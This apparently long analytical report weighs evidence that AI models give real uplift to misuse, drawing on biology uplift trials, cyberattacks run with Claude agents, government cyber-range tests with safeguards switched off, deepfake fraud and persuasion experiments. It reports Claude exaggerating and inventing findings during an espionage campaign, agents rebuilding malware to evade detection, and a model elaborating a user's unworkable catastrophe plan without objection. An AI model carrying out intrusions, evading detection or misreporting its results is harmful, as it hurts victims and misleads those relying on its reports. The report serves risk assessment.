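Better advice should help novices with DNA assembly. If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable approach and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12, raising the AI group's success rate from 16% to about 32%. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that everyone would have succeeded at the same rate as the people who got the design right in 2025.

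The effect on the whole process would be smaller, because only 18% of the AI group produced the virus. If better models improved only the DNA task, completion of the core tasks could rise from 5.2% to at most 18%. That is roughly a tripling of the odds, which a trial of the same size had a 73% chance of detecting. An exact repeat could therefore miss even a nearly ideal improvement in the DNA task, and would probably miss a more realistic one.

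Newer models might also give better advice about producing the virus, and people are more used to working with AI than they were in 2025. Both would increase the uplift. However, Rodriguez and colleagues tested the models' advice without having new novices use it in a laboratory. Their finding is a good reason to expect more uplift if the experiment were repeated, but it does not show how much more.

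After learning the 2025 results, forecasters expected little change, predicting that 7% of an AI group would complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They made these predictions before the new analysis appeared, so they probably attributed more of the failure to poor manual skills than they would now.

Repeating the Active Site trial would be affordable but slow. Righetti puts its cost at $1.9 million, about as much as developing a leading biology test, and says it took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while the participants were working. He proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the faster tests still predict anything about real laboratories.

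Developers are also trying to make the faster tests more realistic. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, on the grounds that tidy charts from published papers may hide the ambiguity of daily work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes another test, in which a model carries out simulated laboratory work. These tests can show whether a model gives the kind of bad advice that held back the 2025 novices, but not whether a beginner could follow good advice.

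### Why experts may matter more

Most of this research concerns novices, because there are many of them and their most obvious obstacle is lack of knowledge. Experts are fewer but much closer to being able to cause harm, so a small amount of help could be enough. They also know which questions to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. Sandberg and Nelson's model of biological attacks also gives reason for concern about experts, since in it a successful attacker is more likely to be skilled than unskilled.

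Experts may also get more out of a model. In OpenAI's 2024 study, experts' accuracy rose more than three times as much as students', though neither gain was statistically significant. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) provides newer, indirect evidence. It tested whether AI agents could decide what to do next in real laboratory projects, given the records up to that point. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory actually decided. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge, but supplying such a hint usually takes an expert.

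The test has only 20 tasks, and the decision a laboratory actually made is not always the only good one. There is also contrary evidence. More than a dozen specialists who tested Claude Mythos Preview for Anthropic found it most helpful in areas where the user knew least. One of them warned that this could be partly an illusion, because people are worse at spotting errors outside their own field.

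#### Anthropic's trial with biologists

Anthropic also ran a planning trial with biologists who had PhD-level training but no background in weapons. They had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each procedure for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have made it fail.

| Who wrote the procedure | Number | Average critical failures |
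|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a group of six who had only the internet. This is clearer evidence of uplift than any of the 2024 studies found. But even the best procedure had two critical failures, and Anthropic had decided in advance that an average below 1.8 per procedure would be notable.

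The groups were small, and comparisons between models are unreliable. In an earlier trial, biologists using the older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than those who later used its successor, but they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. Mythos Preview did about as well alone as with a biologist, which is evidence, at least on this task, against the idea that experts are especially good at drawing out the model's abilities.

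In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. Graders found no plan that both relied heavily on the model's help and was likely to succeed. They noticed that the model would elaborate on a user's unworkable idea without objecting. An expert might catch such an error, but these biologists were working outside their specialties and often did not.

Two months later Anthropic judged that a stronger model, Mythos 5, fell short of its threshold for help with novel weapons, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. It also thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In an outside review of the next version in September 2026, MCNAIR found that Anthropic's conclusion depended mostly on the model's failures when people probed it for expert-level ideas and judgement. Those failures are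 evidence about the quality of the model's advice, but only indirect evidence about what a skilled team could do with it in a laboratory.

#### The missing laboratory trials

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomised trial in which experienced biologists did laboratory work with and without AI. Los Alamos National Laboratory announced in 2024 that it would assess experts, which could have been a first step, but the published pilot used people with no laboratory experience.

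Testing whether AI helps experts is harder than testing whether it helps novices. Experts are harder to recruit than students, and their time costs more, but the larger problem is choosing a task. A trial with novices can use a standard procedure, because most beginners will fail at it. Experts would complete that procedure with or without AI, so they need a task difficult enough that AI could improve their results. The threat that worries people most is a skilled team designing something new, and there is no known right answer to grade such a design against. A realistic task could also create the knowledge that the researchers want to keep from attackers.

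Even trials that test only planning are rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven leading AI companies and listed such a trial only for Anthropic, with groups of eight to ten people. A laboratory trial could begin by giving experienced biologists harmless work that they find difficult, and measure whether they succeed, how long they take and how many attempts they need. Active Site has suggested extending its method to PhD students.

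## AI agents that carry out cyberattacks

Criminals and spies have already used AI in cyberattacks, so in this field the evidence for the third premise, that AI gives malicious actors real uplift, comes from actual attacks as well as trials. The attacks reflect real conditions better than any trial, but they have no control group, so it is hard to tell how much the AI helped.

Most of the evidence also comes from AI companies. Bengio and colleagues relied on those companies' security analyses when they reported growing evidence of AI use in real attacks. Many of the most detailed cases come from Anthropic, which can see how people use its own model, Claude, but not other models.

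### From advice to action

An AI agent carries out a cyberattack itself, while a chatbot can only advise the attacker. The attacker runs the model inside software that developers call scaffolding, which gives the model a goal and a set of tools. The model chooses an action, the scaffolding carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next action. This cycle can repeat thousands of times. In larger systems, one agent divides the job among several others, which work in parallel.

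An AI adviser mainly supplies knowledge, which helps only as far as the user can apply it. In the biology tests by Zhang and colleagues, novices often scored lower than the models they were consulting. An agent acts on its own answers, so the result depends less on the user's skill. This works in hacking because hacking mostly consists of running commands on a computer, whereas growing cells still requires physical work by a person.

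An AI agent supplies labour as well as knowledge. Even a gang of expert hackers can attend to only a few victims at a time. With agents, the number of victims is limited instead by the cost of computing and the time it takes to supervise the agents. Agents could therefore help even a spy agency that already has all the knowledge the model can provide.

An intrusion usually begins with reconnaissance, when the attacker looks for organisations worth attacking and for weak points in their systems. The attacker then gets in, often with a stolen password or through a flaw the victim has not fixed. The first computer is rarely the valuable one, so the attacker collects more passwords and moves from machine to machine (lateral movement). Finally, the attacker copies the data and sells it, studies it or demands money for keeping it private. Attackers can take their time preparing their tools, but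 once inside they have to adapt to a network they have never seen.

### Extortion and espionage in 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and extort money. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data instead of locking victims' computers, as traditional ransomware does. Most ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000.

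Claude both advised the criminal and carried out parts of the attack. It scanned for vulnerable systems, helped with the break-ins, analysed victims' finances to suggest ransom amounts and wrote the ransom notes. The criminal still directed the operation closely. Anthropic concluded that one person using AI can have the impact of an entire criminal team. That is plausible for a campaign of this size, but Anthropic had no similar campaign without AI to compare it with and did not report how many victims paid.

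The next campaign involved much less human work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

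According to Anthropic, Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations per second. People chose the targets and approved the main escalations, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack, using stolen passwords and deciding which data to keep. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the work.

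The 80 to 90% figure measures how much of the work the AI did, not how important that work was. Choosing a target, for example, takes little time but determines what the attack is worth. Anthropic inferred the figure from the pace and pattern of activity on its own service, so it could easily have missed work the group did elsewhere. Somebody also had to build the scaffolding, although it mostly connected Claude to security tools that anyone can download.

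Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The campaign is strong evidence that AI can replace most of the labour in an intrusion. Whether AI makes an intrusion more likely to succeed is a separate question, on which the campaign provides only weak evidence, because nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations the group would have broken into without AI.

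### The 832 banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to a public catalogue of attackers' methods and gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts that scored medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

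The score is the sum of three components: how threatening the user appears, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the observed or potential impact. Security specialists traditionally multiply their components instead:

$$\text{Risk} = \text{Threat} \times \text{Vulnerability} \times \text{Impact}$$

Guru and colleagues add the three components of their risk score instead of multiplying them. Multiplication would make the total zero if any component were zero. This makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, since an attack fails if it lacks something essential. But they also wanted to catch a user who had built working malicious software and had no known victim yet. Such a user would score zero for impact, but with addition the other two components still count toward the total.

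They acknowledge that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will work. An account can score highly without having harmed anyone. The score also leaves out what the same person could have done without Claude, so it measures uplift only indirectly.

The rise from 33% to 56% is too large to be due to chance if the two halves of the year contained similar numbers of accounts. Bias is a more serious problem, because the 832 accounts are the ones that Anthropic caught and knew enough about to classify. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

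Better detection could raise the share of higher-risk attackers among banned accounts even if the attackers had not changed. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk attackers used Claude in each half of the year, and that Anthropic always caught 20% of the low-risk ones. If it caught 10% of the higher-risk attackers in the first half and 25% in the second, their share of the banned accounts would rise from 33% to 56%. To explain the whole trend, the detection rate for higher-risk attackers would have to rise 2.5-fold relative to the rate for low-risk ones. That is possible, since Anthropic was trying hardest to catch the dangerous attackers, but it is a big improvement for one year.

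Users' requests also changed. Development of malicious tools fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%, while searches for user accounts on a victim's systems rose by 8.9% and automated copying of data by 6.2%. The changes are consistent with users moving from preparing attacks to carrying them out, but they are small and could also result from better detection.

Anthropic designed the score and applied it to its own data. Outsiders cannot check the ratings because they do not have the users' conversations. The company has an interest both in appearing vigilant and in making Claude look safe, so the direction of any bias is hard to guess.

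The study's finding about skill bears more directly on uplift. A user's technical sophistication correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28), so differences in skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. If AI were useful only to people who were already good hackers, the correlation should have been stronger. But it could also be weak because an expert who gives Claude only the dull parts of the job would get few points for the model's contribution, however dangerous the expert was.

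GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, although it used only 30 of the catalogued methods and dozens of medium-risk users used about as many. Guru and colleagues attribute its higher score to the group's scaffolding, which let Claude link the stages of an attack and make decisions along the way.

### Espionage and data theft in 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that hackers of every kind it investigated had adopted GTG-1002's methods, and that anyone could download similar scaffolding. Its new cases spanned December 2025 to August 2026.

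One group appeared to be working for Russian intelligence. Anthropic found more than 20 organisations among its targets, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and defence companies. The group stole mail from at least eight organisations and the design of a drone's vision system. It also copied more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. A human operator made each targeting decision, while AI helped with every stage from reconnaissance to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

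The group's agents also checked whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it escaped detection. Defenders have long slowed attackers down by learning to recognise their tools, which forces the attackers to spend weeks or months making new ones. Anthropic warns that, "at least in theory", capable attackers could now rebuild their tools faster than defenders can learn to detect them.

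Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. It then copied login credentials for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another intrusion, the attackers went from one stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records.

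The affiliates often told the AI what they wanted and left it to work out how the victim's systems operated. Anthropic observed that many operators may not have understood those systems themselves, in which case the AI supplied knowledge as well as labour. But ShinyHunters had already carried out several large data thefts, so the clearest change is that its affiliates could work faster and attack more victims.

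The case of a politically motivated hacker in Europe is better evidence of what AI can do for one person. Working alone with stolen access to Claude, the hacker targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. The hacker also built a search engine that let visitors look up supporters of a political movement in tens of millions of stolen records. Before AI agents, a campaign like this would probably have needed a team, though a very talented individual might have managed some of it.

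These cases, like the biological ones in the same report, are unrepresentative. Anthropic also found that greater autonomy did not necessarily mean greater harm. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step.

### What frontier models can do in tests

None of the cyber cases in Anthropic's September report involved its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos families. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, has tested several models that are better at hacking than the ones the attackers in these cases used.

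In AISI's simplest tests, a model has to find a weakness in a system and retrieve a hidden string of text. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete expert-level tests of this kind before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time.

AISI also estimates how long each exercise would take a human expert, then finds the exercise length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this length was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A length that doubles every $d$ months grows by a factor of $2^{12/d}$ in a year. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length was doubling every 8 months, or growing by a factor of about 2.8 a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or a factor of about 5.9 a year.

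Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The six longest exercises would each take an expert 8 to 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so the exercises had become too easy to measure how good it was.

Cyber ranges are harder because the model has to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over a company's network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Another, Cooling Tower, simulates a network that controls industrial equipment. In both ranges, the model starts with access to the network, and nobody defends the network against the attack.

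The newest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no weaknesses that AISI planted. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) adds that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs.

| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
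|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With only ten runs, the difference between three successes and six could easily be luck. The improvement on Zero Energy is much clearer. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in the summer of 2026, never solved it, and by December its successors solved it every time. Even so, 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%.

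GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The model had advantages that an ordinary criminal would not have. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, and a mistake in the setup gave it a head start. There was also no security team watching the network, whereas a real intruder who sets off an alarm may lose access within minutes.

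The Hugging Face break-in shows that agents with reduced safeguards can get into a real company's systems, but those agents used far more computing than a criminal could buy for $50.

AISI's most recent result for a Mythos model, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that Moonshot's model performed similarly to Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security measures, although neither completed AISI's hardest range. Mythos 5 dates from June 2026 and is no longer Anthropic's best model. Kimi's weights have been public since November, so attackers can now run a model with roughly the hacking ability of Mythos 5 on their own computers.

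### Routine preparation and familiar crimes

Most attackers still use AI for more limited tasks. Of the 832 banned accounts, 69% used Claude to develop tools, mostly malicious software, and about 65% used it to make files harder to detect or analyse. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement. A sceptic could reasonably argue that GTG-1002 and the ShinyHunters affiliates are exceptions, and that the typical malicious user uses Claude as a programming assistant.

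This is a good objection to the idea that autonomous attacks had become normal by March 2026, when the data end, but a weaker one to the third premise. Writing malicious software takes skill and time, so help with it is also uplift, and a small minority of users can do most of the damage. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Part of that gap probably comes from how the scores are calculated, since moving through a victim's network is likely to add points for impact.

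The crimes are familiar too. Most were data theft, spying or extortion, which were common long before AI agents. In the September cases, Anthropic found that attackers relied on stolen passwords, deceptive emails and software that victims had failed to update, and it concluded that no operation had depended on an entirely novel technique. However, the European hacker exploited a flaw that nobody had documented before, and a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates used agents to find several previously unknown flaws in security products.

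Anthropic replies that AI has changed the economics of these crimes. An attack is worth attempting if its chance of success $p$ multiplied by its payoff $R$ is greater than its cost $c$, so the lowest chance worth taking is:

$$p = \frac{c}{R}$$

Suppose a successful attack earns $75,000, the lowest ransom in the 2025 extortion campaign. If a skilled hacker's time costs $5,000 per attempt, a figure invented for illustration, at least 6.7% of attempts must succeed to break even. If an agent can make the attempt for $50, as in the fastest Zero Energy run, a success rate of 0.07% is enough. The calculation leaves out the cost of supervising the agent, collecting the ransom and avoiding arrest, all of which still require people. But it shows how AI could make many more organisations worth attacking, even without new kinds of attack.

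If that is already happening, the number of victims should be rising faster than it would have without AI. Anthropic's cases cannot show this, because they cover only attackers the company caught using Claude. But they do show individual attackers handling dozens of targets, which makes an increase likely.

Anthropic reports no deaths or physical destruction from these cases. The closest was at an energy company, where ShinyHunters affiliates claimed they could remotely control the current in electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Data thieves make their money from stolen records and have little reason to damage equipment, so these cases are poor evidence of what an attacker who wanted destruction could do with the same agents, especially now that Mythos Preview has completed the simulated attack on an industrial network in three of ten attempts.

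## Fake media and persuasion

Of the three milestones, photorealistic images are the most directly linked to misuse, and voices and video are now cheap to fake too. Malicious users mainly use such fakes to steal money by impersonating someone, to humiliate or blackmail people with sexual images of them, and to deceive the public about politics.

A fraudster only has to fool one person until they send a payment. A sexual image can hurt the person it depicts even when everyone knows it is fake. Political deception is much harder because it usually has to reach a large audience and change what people believe or do.

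### The video call at Arup

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in the UK, about a "confidential transaction". The employee was suspicious at first, according to Fortune (2024), but then joined a video conference with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reports that, according to police, everyone else on the call was fake and the fraudsters had made the fakes from video and audio on YouTube.

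Dezeen reports that the fake executive asked for 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, and the employee sent HK$200 million (about $25.6 million). The employee discovered the fraud about a week later by contacting headquarters, according to Business Insider. Arup declined to confirm the amount when the press identified it as the victim that May, according to ENR's *Engineer Arup Is Identified as Deepfake Phishing Scheme Victim*.

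The technology may have been simpler than most accounts suggest. Baron Chan, a senior police officer quoted by Tech Monitor, believed that the fraudsters had downloaded videos in advance and added fake voices. A recording cannot answer an unexpected question, so the fraudsters presumably gave the employee little chance to ask one. Chan also thought that the apparent presence of several senior people put subtle pressure on the employee.

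The Arup case is good evidence of uplift, since the video call overcame the suspicion that the message had raised in the employee. But criminals were impersonating executives long before they could fake video. Business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier by email, cost victims $3 billion in 2025, according to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Nobody can know whether a well-written email and a good mimic on the phone would have been enough at Arup.

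### Losses to AI-related fraud

The FBI counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its report for 2025. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses. The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints about internet crime of all kinds that year, with $20.9 billion in losses, according to PPC Land. AI featured in about 2% of those complaints and 4% of the losses.

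The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses. Those scams tend to cause large losses with or without AI, so the higher average doesn't show that AI makes a given scam twice as profitable. Older adults lost $352 million of the total, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. One common method is to clone a relative's voice and call the victim, pretending to be that relative in trouble.

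These figures could be too high or too low. The FBI counts complaints that refer to AI, and a victim of a convincing voice clone may never realise that AI was involved. The bureau warns that the total may be too low. But a victim may also mention AI when it made little difference to the theft. The figures cover only one year, which is not enough to show a trend, and only people who complained to an American agency.

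### Sexual images and blackmail

With an image generator, someone can now make a sexual image of a classmate or colleague from just an ordinary photograph. Blackmailers once had to obtain a real intimate picture or trick the victim into sending one, but they can now threaten people who have never taken such a picture.

The best counts of harmful fake media are of child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. The count depends partly on where the charity's analysts look, and it doesn't measure how many people watched the videos. But better searching is very unlikely to explain a 260-fold increase in a year when video generators improved so much.

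Data on adults are much poorer, as Bengio and colleagues found for sexual images made without consent. Victims may be too ashamed to report the images or may not know they exist. Crime statistics that measure financial losses also miss most of the harm. Extortion is not among the ten costliest crimes on IC3's list for 2025, although a victim who pays nothing may still suffer for years.

### Elections in 2024 and 2026

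Many experts expected the 2024 US election to be the "first AI election". They warned that generative AI could flood voters with deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people) and fabricated evidence of fraud, according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026).

AI fakes did not appear on the predicted scale in the 2024 elections. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content about elections, politics and social issues made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified during that year's major elections. Sayash Kapoor, who led the work on the marginal risk of open models, and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political uses of AI in elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and judged that the deceptive content would have cost little to make without AI. Meta had an interest in reporting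 a low figure, and fact-checkers see little of what people send each other privately. Even so, fakes on the predicted scale would have been hard to miss.

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the American midterm elections of November 2026, according to figures from the journalism institute Poynter cited in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). That was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which was therefore at most about $60,000. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party produced 90% of the advertisements.

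The advertisements do not seem to have swayed voters. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports heavy Republican losses and a win in the Texas Senate race for James Talarico, one of the candidates most targeted by deepfakes. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, but quotes experts who think the real damage may be deeper division and less trust.

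The Republican loss is weak evidence about the effect of the advertisements, because Republicans might have lost by more without them. Many of the advertisements may not have been deceptive, since a campaign can use AI to save on filming. The loss is still evidence against the idea that a large supply of synthetic video is enough to decide an election.

Safeguards did not explain the lack of effect. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports on tests of popular chatbots that the Brennan Center, a policy institute, ran during 2026. The chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but the centre found serious flaws in their safeguards against fake images. Most of the chatbots also failed to recognise AI-generated media, including media they had made themselves.

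### How well language models persuade

Unlike a video advertisement, a chatbot can answer each person's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The study measured persuasion as the difference in average agreement between these participants and a control group.

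The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's opinions by 11.8 points on average. Talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it wrote. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Larger models were modestly more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

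Telling the model to use facts and evidence was the most effective strategy. It raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, while storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values did less well. But the more claims a model made, the less accurate they tended to be. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims did not seem to be what made it persuasive, because telling another model to invent information did not make that model more persuasive.

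Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would be most persuasive. Choosing replies this way raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist with a modest budget could do the same and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. A cheap technique can therefore matter more for persuasion than general capability.

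#### AI against human experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants to compare AI models with human debaters. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. The table shows effects in points relative to a non-political chat.

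| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants could barely tell which persuaders were giving them false information.

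The AI also changed what people did. In a final experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a canvasser. A fraudster would find that skill useful, though giving away part of a small bonus is very different from sending one's savings to a stranger.

Among participants who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

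The larger problem for a propagandist is getting people to talk. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the participants were being paid. If a share $s$ of the population has such a conversation and each person moves by $e$ points, average opinion moves by:

$$\Delta = s \times e$$

If a campaign persuaded 1% of adults to take part, an effect of 12.9 points would move average opinion by 0.13 points at first and about 0.02 points some months later. These points measure agreement with a statement, and a change in votes could be even smaller.

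Secret control of a popular chatbot appears more dangerous than a network of fake accounts. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a survey in which 8% of American adults had asked a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If all of them had a conversation as persuasive as those in the experiment, average opinion would move by about one point, enough to matter in a close contest. This is an upper bound for that group, because most people ask chatbots for facts such as the date of the vote.

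### Nine influence operations

Propagandists have used AI mainly to produce more material. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes nine influence operations that used Claude and rates most of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for material that stayed within one community on one platform, to Category Six.

| Operation | Output | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts made to look like ordinary citizens' opinions | One |
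| Commercial network run from France | At least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites | Two |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts and false dossiers | Two |
| Network aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition group | Impersonation of an activist and invented spokespeople | Two |
| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Campaign plans and propaganda in six languages | Three |
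| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | At least 300 invented stories for videos and livestreams | Three |
| Campaign linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake accounts and ghost-written testimony for the United Nations | Three |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Daily radio content and forged government documents | Four |
| Staff and contractors of Russian state media | Articles and broadcast scripts | Not rated |

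Most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement. The operations that reached the most people used radio and television stations that already had an audience. Anthropic stopped several others before they could build an audience, so detection partly explains their failure. The scale measures how far material spread, not whether anyone believed it.

Ahmed describes an OpenAI report from October 2026 on a later Iranian operation. The operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. Some legitimate outlets published them.

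The Iranian opposition network's use of Claude most resembled the conversations in the persuasion experiments. Its operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise AI was involved. People may be easier to persuade when they think they are talking to someone they trust, so experiments with strangers could understate the effect of this method.

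### Can diffuse harm be catastrophic?

Fake media could arguably cause a catastrophe through the sum of many smaller harms, such as millions of frauds that each ruin a family. Recorded losses are still far from that scale. AI-related losses reported to the FBI would have to grow about 110-fold to reach $100 billion a year, roughly a third of a percent of American economic output. Underreporting narrows the gap, but it would have to be enormous to close it. Financial losses also leave out the suffering of people who have been blackmailed or humiliated, and there is no agreed way to total that suffering and compare it with deaths.

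A more serious argument concerns trust in evidence. Courts, journalists and voters rely on recordings because recordings used to be hard to fake. In Bayesian terms, the odds that an event happened, once a recording of it appears, are:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{recording} \mid \text{event happened})}{P(\text{recording} \mid \text{event did not happen})}$$

When fakes are easy to make, a video is more likely to appear even if the event it shows never happened, so it is weaker evidence. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a minister took a bribe, and then sees a video of it. If such a video is 500 times as likely to appear when the bribe is real as when it isn't, the viewer should become 98% confident. If fakes are so common that the ratio is only 5, the viewer should be only 36% confident. Even if nobody believes a fake, sensible viewers can learn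 less from real videos, and a guilty minister benefits from their doubt.

Convincing fakes make it easier to dismiss real evidence as fake, a benefit researchers call the liar's dividend. In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump falsely claimed that AI had created the crowd in a photograph of a Kamala Harris rally. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports that experts feared voters in the midterms would start to doubt what was real. If people could dismiss any evidence of corruption, electoral fraud or atrocities, governments would be much harder to hold to account.

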